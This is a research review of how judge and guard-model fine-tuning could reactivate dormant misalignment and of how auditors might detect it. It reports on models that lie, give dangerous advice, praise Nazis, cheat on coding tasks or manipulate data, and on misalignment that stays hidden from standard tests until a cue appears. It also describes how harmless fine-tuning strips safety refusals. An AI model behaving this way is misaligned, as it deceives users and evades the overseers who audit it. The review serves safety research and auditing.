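A simpler explanation is that two behaviours described in the same text end up close together in the network, so training on one spills over to the other. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that other researchers have proposed this for emergent misalignment. It could also explain most of Hahm and colleagues' results, although chaining would require the spillover to pass through the shared behaviour.

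Researchers could test the two explanations by writing documents in which both behaviours appear on the same page but belong to different characters, such as a duck who explains science and a rival who tells people to drop their friends. Teaching the duck voice should still make the model discourage friendships if closeness in the text is enough, but not if the model selects a character. Researchers could also repeat the original experiment with an explicit request for a duck voice in every training prompt. Anyone might talk like a duck when asked to, so the answers would no longer point to Ducky in particular.

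Nadaf tested in one 14-billion-parameter model whether harmful training data act as evidence about their author or whether broad misalignment is a by-product of optimisation. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave the model identical answers to read after prompts describing the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in activations between the two conditions were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing the directions of these differences during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned responses from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

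This suggests that the model already represented something like a reckless character and that the training made use of it. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and Nadaf didn't test whether it could still portray a reckless character. The account also fits less well with another measurement, in which the first training step on ordinary chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did.

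Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. This damage can't mainly explain the couplings, because Mickey Mouse's voice should then have brought out the hostility to friendship about as often as the duck's did. It could still matter for judges that give ratings, since even harmless training moved GPT-4o's ratings towards the extremes.

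### What a model might associate with evaluators

For a judge, the harmless behaviour is acting as an evaluator, so the risk depends on what else the base model associates with evaluators. Pretraining text includes fair, conscientious examiners, but also sneering critics, corrupt judges and teachers with favourites. It now also includes many papers on AI judges, some of which report that these judges favour longer answers or the answer that comes first. A model might learn from these papers that AI judges favour long answers, much as the other model learned that Pangolin answers in German. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by training a model on such papers before making it a judge.

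The most direct evidence on how models represent evaluators is fairly reassuring. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three models to play 275 roles and compared their average activations. The roles differed most along an axis with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and the default assistant at the other. Evaluators, reviewers and examiners were among the roles closest to the assistant. The pattern was nearly identical in the one pretrained model they checked. A model that learns to evaluate may therefore not need to move far from the character developers have already audited.

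However, this measures only how much a role resembles the assistant. Two evaluators could resemble it equally, and one could still show favouritism.

The kind of evaluator a model imitates can affect its verdicts. In *SLMJury*, telling Llama 3.1 8B to be a lenient judge lowered its accuracy by 10 points, and telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its by 12 when it could reason at length. Stronger judges' accuracy barely changed. These instructions asked directly for leniency or strictness, so the results don't show that taking on an evaluator's role also brings out unrelated traits.

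Human stereotypes are also an unreliable guide to a model's associations. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies' political answers changed, but mostly in the same way and with no clear lean. The copies may have learned to voice opinions, or become less coherent. With about 100 training examples per copy and nine political questions, the study is too small to show which explanation is right.

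### When judge training would reactivate a trait

On the character-selection account, judge fine-tuning would bring out a dormant trait only if the base model linked that trait to evaluators, directly or through a chain of associations. The training verdicts would also have to be better evidence of that kind of evaluator than of an assistant following instructions. This second condition is hard to meet because every judging prompt asks for a verdict, just as the harmless version of the insecure-code prompts asked for insecure code, so giving one is only weak evidence of the model's character. Written explanations can carry a contemptuous tone that nobody asked for, which is stronger evidence, so training on them is riskier than training on single-letter verdicts.

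Judge training at least uses a format that can change a model's character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

Training on the verdicts must also leave the trait intact, which is most likely if the trait affects only choices between equally good answers or appears outside judging.

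Even where a coupling exists, it will probably be weaker than Ducky's. Half of the text in the first training stage was about a single invented character, whose two behaviours always went together. Real text about evaluators is sparse in pretraining data and describes them inconsistently. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether couplings form in realistic pretraining data. They tested only models of 9 and 20 billion parameters, and trained none of them as judges. But side effects don't always require planted documents. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) produced 6,575 fine-tuning datasets that brought out behaviours without any such documents.

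### A cheaper test for auditors

An audit that only questions the base model could miss a coupling. The models trained on text about Quanquer never said they wanted to conquer humanity, even when the researchers asked about their ultimate goal. Fine-tuning the model during the audit helps only if the auditor picks the right behaviour to teach, and teaching the Quanquer model an interest in AI would have revealed nothing.

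The developer of a future judge already knows which behaviour the fine-tuning will teach, which gives an auditor an advantage. The prompting result suggests an easy way to use this knowledge. Before any judge training, the auditor can instruct the base model to act as an evaluator, rerun the safety questions, and compare the answers with those it gives without the instruction. The auditor should also test the prompted model's verdicts on matched pairs of answers.

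One prompt isn't enough, because the wording affects how often the second behaviour appears. For Quanquer, it appeared in 21% of responses with one wording and 62% with another. The auditor could also include some of the planned training verdicts in the prompt, since Marks and colleagues report that examples in a prompt can shift the same character traits as fine-tuning. Prompting revealed all three planted couplings, but a weaker one might appear only after thousands of training examples, so the finished judge still needs to be tested too.

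## Safety training undone by benign fine-tuning, in chat models and guard models

Before safety training, a chat model will help with many harmful requests, and afterwards it refuses most of them. The earlier behaviour is still dormant in the model, though nobody planted it, and fine-tuning on harmless data can bring it back.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that benign fine-tuning can weaken safety training in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat. They fine-tuned both models on public collections of everyday instructions and answers, then sent them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca collection, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on a second collection, Dolly,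 weakened safety slightly less.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Mixing in refusal examples helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of answer 22.1% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca data that included 1,000 refusal examples.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might work against it. They didn't test whether the models could still recognise harmful requests, which a judge may have to do instead of refusing them.

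### The route from recognition to refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that the models can still recognize harmful content after harmless fine-tuning. On their account, a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and safety training mostly teaches it to route those representations to a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disrupts this routing but leaves the representations in place.

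In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received extra safety training, on either 256 or 10,000 examples, until it complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark. Fine-tuning all of its weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised compliance to 85.7% in the version trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6% in the version trained on 10,000. The same fine-tuning damaged other abilities less. A Llama model trained on science questions lost 13.5 points of accuracy, and a Qwen model lost 4.7.

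Some earlier researchers had blamed the loss of safety after benign fine-tuning on a few unusual examples that push the weights directly against safety training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the 100 examples with the least such conflict, and the models still complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

To look for the surviving representations, they decoded the activations at each layer ℓ as if they were the model's final ones. This gives every word a score z(ℓ), from which they calculated

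m(ℓ) = max z(ℓ) over refusal words − max z(ℓ) over compliance words.

In the safe model, m is positive near the output, so the answer opens with a refusal. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rises through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rises earlier and ends up higher.

They also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights, using the largest eigenvalue of

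F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, and the sum runs over N harmful prompts. After fine-tuning, this value rose 11.2-fold in one component of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold in the same test for science answers. Part of the rise may simply restate the result, because these gradients tend to be small when a model is almost certain to refuse and larger when it isn't. The more useful finding is that the rise was confined to the last layers, while sensitivity in the middle layers kept falling.

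In another test, copying the safe model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original margin m. A copy at that point would restore most of the margin wherever the damage had occurred, because the model does almost no computation between its last layer and its choice of a word.

The evidence from recovery is stronger. Ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back down to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to recognise the benchmark's whole range of harmful requests, so it must have kept most of that ability. Making the answer begin with "I'm sorry" also reduced compliance, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other, without changing any weights. This is weaker evidence, since a model that has started to apologise may go on to refuse any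 request.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, reached a compatible conclusion by removing weights. They set to zero the weights that most helped a model write harmful answers, except any that mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed at most about 0.001% of all weights, but the models became much worse at writing harmful answers, even when the researchers had also disabled refusals. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) builds a defence on the same distinction, reinforcing refusals during fine-tuning on the grounds that a model may still represent harm after it has stopped refusing.

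Orgad and colleagues also found that safety training does more than teach a model to refuse. In safety-trained models, the weights used to write harmful answers were easier to separate from those used for ordinary tasks than in models without such training.

For a developer, the training method matters as much as the mechanism. After LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, the Llama models complied with 2.4% to 24.5% of harmful requests, and the Qwen models with no more than 4.5%. With 5,000 examples, which is fewer than judge training often uses, LoRA protected the Llama models much less, and they complied with 31.2% to 58.8% of harmful requests.

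### Why this is reactivation

To call this reactivation, we need to know how the model behaved before safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, could measure this because they trained their own chat models from the pretrained Llama 2. A 7-billion-parameter version trained only to follow instructions gave unsafe answers to 63.3% of harmful requests. Adding about 7,700 safety examples to the training lowered the rate to 3.3%. Fine-tuning this safer version on Alpaca raised the rate to 32.3%, and fine-tuning it instead on summaries of chat conversations raised it to 29.7%.

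The harmless datasets seem to have undone the suppression rather than taught the model a new tendency to comply with anything. In the version without safety training, the same datasets lowered the rate from 63.3% to 55.3% and 55.7%. The evidence is less clear for a 13-billion-parameter model. Alpaca again lowered the rate in the version without safety training, but the conversation summaries raised it from 71% to 85%.

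Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning concealed the disposition to refuse, since a handful of examples brought it back. An auditor who lightly retrains a judge could therefore see its refusals return, but that would be little evidence of how the judge behaves as deployed.

### Training data that resembles the safety data

Hsiung and colleagues mainly asked whether safety training lasts longer when it doesn't resemble the later fine-tuning. For each fine-tuning dataset, they chose the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to it, an equal number that were least similar, and a random set. They measured similarity by comparing a model's activations at the last token of each answer.

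In all eight comparisons on harmless data without an added defence, the models with similar safety data ended up less safe than those with dissimilar safety data, by 3 to 10.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for the 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on conversation summaries, which gave unsafe answers 80.3% of the time with similar safety data and 70.0% with dissimilar data. Some of that gap may have existed before fine-tuning, when the 13-billion-parameter models averaged 16.7% unsafe answers with 5,000 similar examples and 10.3% with dissimilar ones.

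Safety judges are trained on requests for weapons, scams and malware, which also appear in safety training. If fine-tuning weakens refusals more when its data resembles the safety-training data, turning a chat model into a safety judge should weaken them more than turning it into a judge of mathematics. However, Hsiung and colleagues varied the safety data and kept the fine-tuning task fixed, whereas a judge developer chooses the task and can't change the safety data. They also measured similarity at the end of the answer, where a safety example has a refusal and a judging example has a verdict. By this measure, the two kinds of data may be less alike than their shared topics suggest.

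Repetition within the fine-tuning data may also matter. Hsiung and colleagues picked 100 similar Alpaca examples, all asking for lists. Fine-tuning on these raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3.3% to 69.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model with the full safety data, more than twice the rate after fine-tuning on all of Alpaca. Judging data is very repetitive too, but it may not have the same effect, because a model would answer many harmful requests with a list of steps, not a verdict.

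A judge that refuses to discuss a dangerous answer can't grade it, so a developer may want to train some refusals away. Orgad and colleagues saw this problem in some of their pruned models, which refused even when asked only to detect or explain harm. When the researchers supplied the opening words of an answer, they found that the models had kept most of these abilities. A developer who tries to repair a judge by training it on examples of refusals could end up with one that recognises harm but won't give a verdict.

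A judge's loss of refusals matters more if it also writes corrected answers, or if someone later uses it as an assistant. The loss could also matter if the text under review contains instructions, because a judge that follows them might write something its base model would have refused.

### Three guard models after harmless fine-tuning

The most direct test of benign fine-tuning on judges comes from guard models, which label inputs or outputs as safe or harmful. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them: IBM's Granite Guardian (2 billion parameters), Meta's LlamaGuard 3 (8 billion) and WildGuard, which is built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They trained each one on 2,000 Alpaca examples, three times over, with a form of LoRA, to imitate a company that adapts a guard to its own field without bad intent.

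They gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify each output as a refusal, as compliance, or as ambiguous if it matched neither.

They also examined activations on 80 prompts, half of them harmful. One measure, the Fisher score, shows how well the activations separate the two kinds of prompt:

FS = |μ₁ − μ₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the average spreads around them. Another measure, CKA, compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. It is 1 if the arrangements match and 0 if they have nothing in common. Each cell below gives the value for the original guard, then after fine-tuning, then after fine-tuning with a protective penalty.

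| Guard | Refusals | Ambiguous outputs | Fisher score | Distance between averages | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% → 75% | 15% → 100% → 20% | 0.68 → 0.00 → 0.55 | 12.19 → 0.00 → 11.36 | 1.00 → 0.00 → 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 5% → 15% → 25% | 90% → 75% → 65% | 0.62 → 0.47 → 0.54 | 12.34 → 9.97 → 11.25 | 1.00 → 0.83 → 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% → 20% | 65% → 90% → 80% | 0.97 → 1.01 → 1.08 | 11.03 → 7.94 → 8.64 | 1.00 → 0.83 → 0.86 |

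Granite Guardian stopped refusing altogether, and its activations no longer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues explain this with a specialisation hypothesis, that a guard model represents harm in only a few directions in its activations, which makes it efficient but easy to break. As evidence, they report that 77% of the change in Granite's activations fell within 32 directions they had identified as important for safety. But the figure for WildGuard was 65%, and its activations didn't collapse in this way.

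After fine-tuning, WildGuard's refusals fell from seven prompts to one, but its Fisher score held steady. The average activations for harmful and harmless prompts moved closer together, but the spread around each average shrank by about as much, so the two groups were still as easy to tell apart. This looks like the routing account, in which the model still recognises harmful prompts but responds to them differently. It also counts against the researchers' conclusion that the Fisher score and CKA predict a guard's behaviour. WildGuard and LlamaGuard had the same CKA after fine-tuning, but WildGuard's refusals fell while LlamaGuard's rose.

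LlamaGuard's separation weakened without disappearing. Its rise in refusals, from one prompt to three, is too small to mean much.

The protective penalty discourages the guard's activations from moving in the safety directions during fine-tuning. The total loss is

L = L_task + λ Σ |w ⊙ Uᵀ(h − h₀)|²,

averaged over the safety prompts and summed over several layers. Here h and h₀ are the activations of the guard in training and of the original guard, and Uᵀ picks out the 32 safety directions. The weights w put more emphasis on directions with larger activations, and ⊙ means that each direction is multiplied by its own weight. The strength λ grows when the task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions, and shrinks when they agree.

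With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts and complied with one of the 20. Its internal measures also recovered, but the researchers measured them on the same prompts they used for the penalty in training, so some recovery was to be expected.

### Problems with the guard-model test

The keyword scores are hard to interpret because guard models are meant to output labels. Before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard's outputs were already ambiguous, probably because it was writing "safe" or "unsafe" as intended. Such a test can't distinguish a guard that labels correctly from one that mislabels everything. A better test would compare each guard's labels with known answers before and after fine-tuning.

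The exact zeros for Granite Guardian are also suspicious. A distance of 0.00 means that harmful and harmless prompts produced the same average activations to two decimal places, and the similarity between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning was also 0.00. All of these values would be zero if the fine-tuned model's activations were zero or invalid numbers, which can happen when low-precision training goes wrong. In that case, the penalty may have helped mainly by keeping training stable. This is a guess, but it would explain why a fairly mild fine-tune broke one guard completely and the others only partly. Asking the fine-tuned Granite Guardian harmless questions would help test this explanation. If it answered those with nonsense too, the failure wouldn't be specific to safety.

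The researchers ran a larger test of WildGuard on four benchmarks of harmful requests, using LlamaGuard 3 to score the responses. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that LlamaGuard 3 marks stray letters as unsafe, so a change in WildGuard's output format could have affected these figures. The test also gives little evidence about whether WildGuard's labels were right, because it again measured what the model wrote in response to attacks.

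The main limitation of this result is the training data. Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions, so Hossain and colleagues were in effect turning guards back into assistants, whereas judge fine-tuning turns an assistant into a judge. Their experiment is more relevant to developers who adapt an existing judge, but even they would probably use labelled examples, which give the judge practice at its task.

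### A broken judge and a biased one

If Granite Guardian did collapse as Hossain and colleagues describe, it lost its competence but didn't acquire a preference for harmful content. It complied with none of the 20 prompts. Incoherent output from a guard is dangerous if the surrounding software allows anything the guard doesn't label "unsafe", but incoherence is a different fault from favouring harmful content and much easier to notice.

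The difference shows in how often the judge labels harmful text unsafe and how often it labels harmless text unsafe. Suppose these rates start at 95% and 5%. A judge that has lost its competence might score 50% on both. One that has become lenient might score 70% and 1%, so it still tells the two kinds of text apart but lets more harmful text through. A judge with a bad disposition could keep its overall rates almost unchanged and pass harmful text only when it benefits one company or attacks one group. An ordinary accuracy test would expose the first judge immediately and the lenient one fairly soon, but it could miss the biased one unless the auditor tested that company or group separately.

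*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, makes a similar separation for chat models by measuring capability, coherence and refusals alongside each kind of misaligned behaviour. This keeps a model that has only become less able or more compliant from counting as misaligned. Guard models need the same measurements, with label accuracy in place of refusals.

### Grading harmful text and writing it

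A safety judge may read thousands of harmful answers during training. Whether this affects its own behaviour depends partly on which words count towards the loss. If the developer computes the loss over the whole example, the judge also learns to write the harmful answer it is reviewing. Training doesn't reward the judge for producing that text if only the verdict counts.

Orgad and colleagues found little overlap among the sets of weights a model uses to write harmful answers, refuse, explain harm and detect it. This suggests that training on verdicts alone might leave harmful writing largely unchanged. But their results came from removing those weights, whereas training can change many weights at once, including some that the task doesn't need.

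Judge training can change how a model answers questions. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) describes a model for images and text that was trained by reinforcement learning solely to choose the better response in each of about 40,000 pairs. The model also became better at answering questions itself. Its developers had removed GPT's written explanations from the data, so the model had to work out its own reasons, and this practice at reasoning may account for much of the improvement. The result concerns ability and doesn't show whether judge training would also change a model's willingness to do harm.

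No published study appears to have run the same safety audit on one model before and after judge fine-tuning. Insecure code would be a good first test, because training a model to write it can cause emergent misalignment, and small specialist judges can learn to score the same code for security. Researchers could train one copy of a model to write the insecure code, a second to give it bad marks and a third to give it good marks, then ask all three the same everyday questions. If reading the code is enough to cause misalignment, both judges should become misaligned. If the effect depends on what the model's answers imply about its character, as in the account by Marks and colleagues, only the judge that gives good marks should become misaligned. A fourth copy, trained to give the same code random marks, would show how much of any change comes from fine-tuning in general.

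A judge that outputs only a number can't answer everyday questions. But if the researchers train it with LoRA, they can restore the original word-predicting layer and keep the matrices LoRA added. The model could then write again, with the changes from judge training still in its lower layers. The researchers would also need to audit the judge's scores, since a change that appears in conversation may not affect its verdicts.

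## Benign fine-tuning that left misalignment hidden behind a cue

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code that came with no warning to the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, where it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, and a copy trained on secure code didn't show it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers at 20% on ordinary questions and 65% when the prompts evoked a coding task.

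After a model has been trained on harmful data, later harmless training can bring its rate of misaligned answers on standard test prompts close to zero without doing the same for prompts that resemble the harmful data. The model is then conditionally misaligned, with that resemblance as the cue. Judge fine-tuning is usually harmless training of this sort, so it could make a model appear aligned on a standard safety test while the prompts it receives as a judge still contain the cue.

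Not every model is prone to emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o by training the model on either insecure code or bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only two of 12 open models were clearly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the two newest of the eight open models were the least susceptible.

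### Diluting the harmful data

Bad examples are usually a small part of a much larger training set. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each, and repeated the experiment with three training runs. Another model scored the answers, and those that were coherent but harmful counted as misaligned.

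The models answered each question as written, and again under a system prompt that told them to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The template had a placeholder for code but no harmful request.

| Training | Model | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
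| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

The cue doesn't have to be exact. Putting the question inside the code of a small web application also raised the rate, and so did a note that the user was a Python programmer.

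Code looks very different from conversation, so the researchers also tested a cue that was only a change of subject. They made a dataset of recipes in which the ones for fish included a poison such as oleander leaves. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions too.

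Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit the bad examples either by behaving worse in general or by behaving worse when the prompt resembles those examples. Good conversations in the mixture work against the general change but don't fully remove the local one. The local change appears only when the cue is present, but it then extends to subjects far from code, with the model giving harmful advice and endorsing extreme views.

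### Good training after bad training

Judge fine-tuning is more like the last row of the table, where the good data came after the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions was close to zero. With the code template, it was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%.

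This result shows both concealment and a large real reduction. The template still brought out misaligned behaviour that the ordinary test no longer detected, whereas GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the template. But the rate under the template was only 0.41%, or about ten of roughly 2,400 answers, compared with 25.0% for the models trained on 90% insecure code. The good conversations must therefore have removed most of the cued behaviour as well.

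The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and also with a different set of good examples. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the cue still triggered some misalignment after fine-tuning on about 43,000 good conversations.

The order of training probably matters because a mixture keeps training the model to write insecure code until the end, while a later stage of good conversations does not. A judge's base model may have been trained on a mixture containing harmful examples before the developer trained it as a judge. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test that sequence, so neither 22.3% nor 0.41% is a safe estimate for such a judge.

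Results on the ordinary test can improve with much less data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and retrained it for 35 steps of four examples each. Retraining on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and retraining on good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training on another subject may therefore stop bad behaviour from spreading but reduce the original behaviour less. If a base model learned bad behaviour from code, training it to judge essays would be training on another subject.

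Some of this speed may be due to answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and further risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. A judge's verdicts are often far shorter than chat answers, so if a test soon after judge training finds no misalignment, the change of style may be part of the reason.

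In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on well-behaved examples about a subject such as privacy made all four models more misaligned on that subject, and usually had less effect on other subjects. One small Llama model's misalignment reached 31.2% on privacy questions. Safety judges train on such subjects, but these models were trained to answer questions rather than to judge.

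Harmless-looking data can also make a model misaligned if it comes from a misaligned teacher. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained Llama students on a misaligned teacher's answers to harmless prompts, after filtering out visibly bad answers. The students' average misalignment rate was 57.6%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Training on mathematics problems instead gave a rate of 25.6%. The teacher and students started from the same model, but a judge and the stronger model that supplies its verdicts often do not.

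### When the cue is the kind of task

The type of task can also act as a cue. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model in real coding environments, where it learned to cheat on its tasks and then misbehaved more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts reduced misalignment on chat-style tests to zero. But Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks. This 70% is a share of the earlier misalignment, so it isn't comparable with the 0.41%, which is a share of all answers.

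Judging is neither chat nor agent work, so developers can learn little about it from either kind of test. Askin and colleagues offer some help because they varied task and subject separately. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained models on bad examples from one combination at a time, and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks.

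Critique is the closest of these tasks to judging. If judging works similarly, a base model that learned bad habits from giving advice would show them less as a judge, while one that learned them from writing bad critiques would show them more as a judge than in the conversations most audits use.

Good examples had a broader effect than bad ones. Training on good examples from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts that covered all four tasks. This is better evidence of real removal than a test with only chat questions. But the researchers didn't design the prompts to imitate the harmful data, so the prompts could have failed to trigger some cued behaviour.

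A model that misbehaves more in one context than in another doesn't prove that fine-tuning has hidden anything. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), models checked whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and wrote a report. They misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal.

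### The judge's template

A judge usually sees the same instructions, labels and required output format every time, and a format alone can act as a cue. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned from 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each answer had to appear between a start marker and an end marker. Afterwards, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked to give its name in this format, but behaved normally without it.

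Models can learn such associations by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found several in Tülu 3. Its training data included extraction tasks with phrases such as "You will be shown" and requests for a yes-or-no answer. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this style, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3 wrote 70% less on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2 changed little. Many judging prompts use similar phrases, so a judge built on Tülu 3 might reason less than its developer expects.

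Format can also affect a guard's decisions. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a guard for coding agents, was 6.1 percentage points less accurate when the same rules were written in JSON than in prose, and the JSON version leaned towards allowing requests. Like the Tülu 3 result, this concerns accuracy, not misalignment. The direct evidence that an output format can bring out misalignment comes from the Python template and the start and end markers, both of which resembled the format of the harmful training data.

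Explicitly requesting the bad behaviour in the training prompts only partly prevents misalignment. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code that a teacher had asked for, it looked aligned on ordinary questions, as the character-selection account predicts. But when Dubiński and colleagues wrapped the questions in a similar request for teaching materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Judging prompts always ask for a verdict, so training a judge on bad verdicts might similarly cause misalignment that appears only when the judging template is used.

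If the judge is trained on good verdicts, the template should be one of the safer contexts, because every training example follows it with a correct judgement. This trains directly against any misbehaviour the template would otherwise trigger, so it resembles retraining on secure code more than retraining on health advice. However, a bias that correct verdicts don't contradict could still survive in the template. The judge might also learn to behave well only inside the template, and an audit that used only the template would miss any misbehaviour that appears when someone rewords the instructions.

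### Emergent misalignment in reward models

The format of harmful training data affects how far the misalignment spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the harmful prompts but kept their content, and the resulting misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Misalignment from harmful preference data might therefore spread only weakly.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* trained reward models on 1,000 pairs with inverted labels about a single subject, either medicine or finance. The Llama-based models then preferred harmful advice in 86.0% and 97.3% of pairs on the seven other subjects, up from zero. They lost only about 5 points on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and still scored higher than an unmodified Qwen-based model from the same developer. On the benchmark's safety questions they lost 6.6 and 11.0 points, but the preference for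 harm did not become dominant there the way it had for advice.

A developer who relied on the overall score could easily have accepted either model. The misalignment was strongest on prompts that resembled the training data, although these reward models did not go through later harmless training that could have hidden it.

The control experiment is closer to normal judge training. The same Llama-based reward model was trained on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair marked as better. Before this training, it scored the harmful answer higher in none of the 799 test pairs. Afterward, it did so in 9.5% of them, and in 22.2% of the medical pairs. The average gap between its scores for sound and harmful answers shrank from about 37 to 3. On the kind of open-ended questions used to test for emergent misalignment, it scored the harmful answer higher in only 0.1%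 of pairs.

The researchers note that the politer answers were also vaguer, and that the harmful answers tended to be reassuring. The model may have learned to favour reassurance, which would be a new bias rather than the return of a dormant one. Either way, harmless judge training changed its verdicts on harmful advice, and the change barely showed in its answers to open-ended questions.

### Two audits of the same judge

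Suppose a developer builds a judge from a base model that was previously trained on insecure code. The judge compares two answers and returns a short structured record with fields for its reasons and verdict.

Suppose an auditor asks the judge eight questions without a cue, 300 times each. If the judge gives misaligned answers 0.04% of the time, roughly the rate in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations, there is almost a 40% chance that none of the 2,400 answers will be misaligned. If the auditor adds a cue that raises the rate to 0.41%, at least one misaligned answer is almost certain. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the auditor needs about 7,500 prompts without the cue or about 730 with it.

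Another auditor copies the judge's real template, including the system prompt and the output format. The question is still how to make a quick buck, but the template adds two answers of similar length and tone, one suggesting freelance work and the other a fraud. The auditor runs many such pairs in both orders and counts how often the judge picks the fraud.

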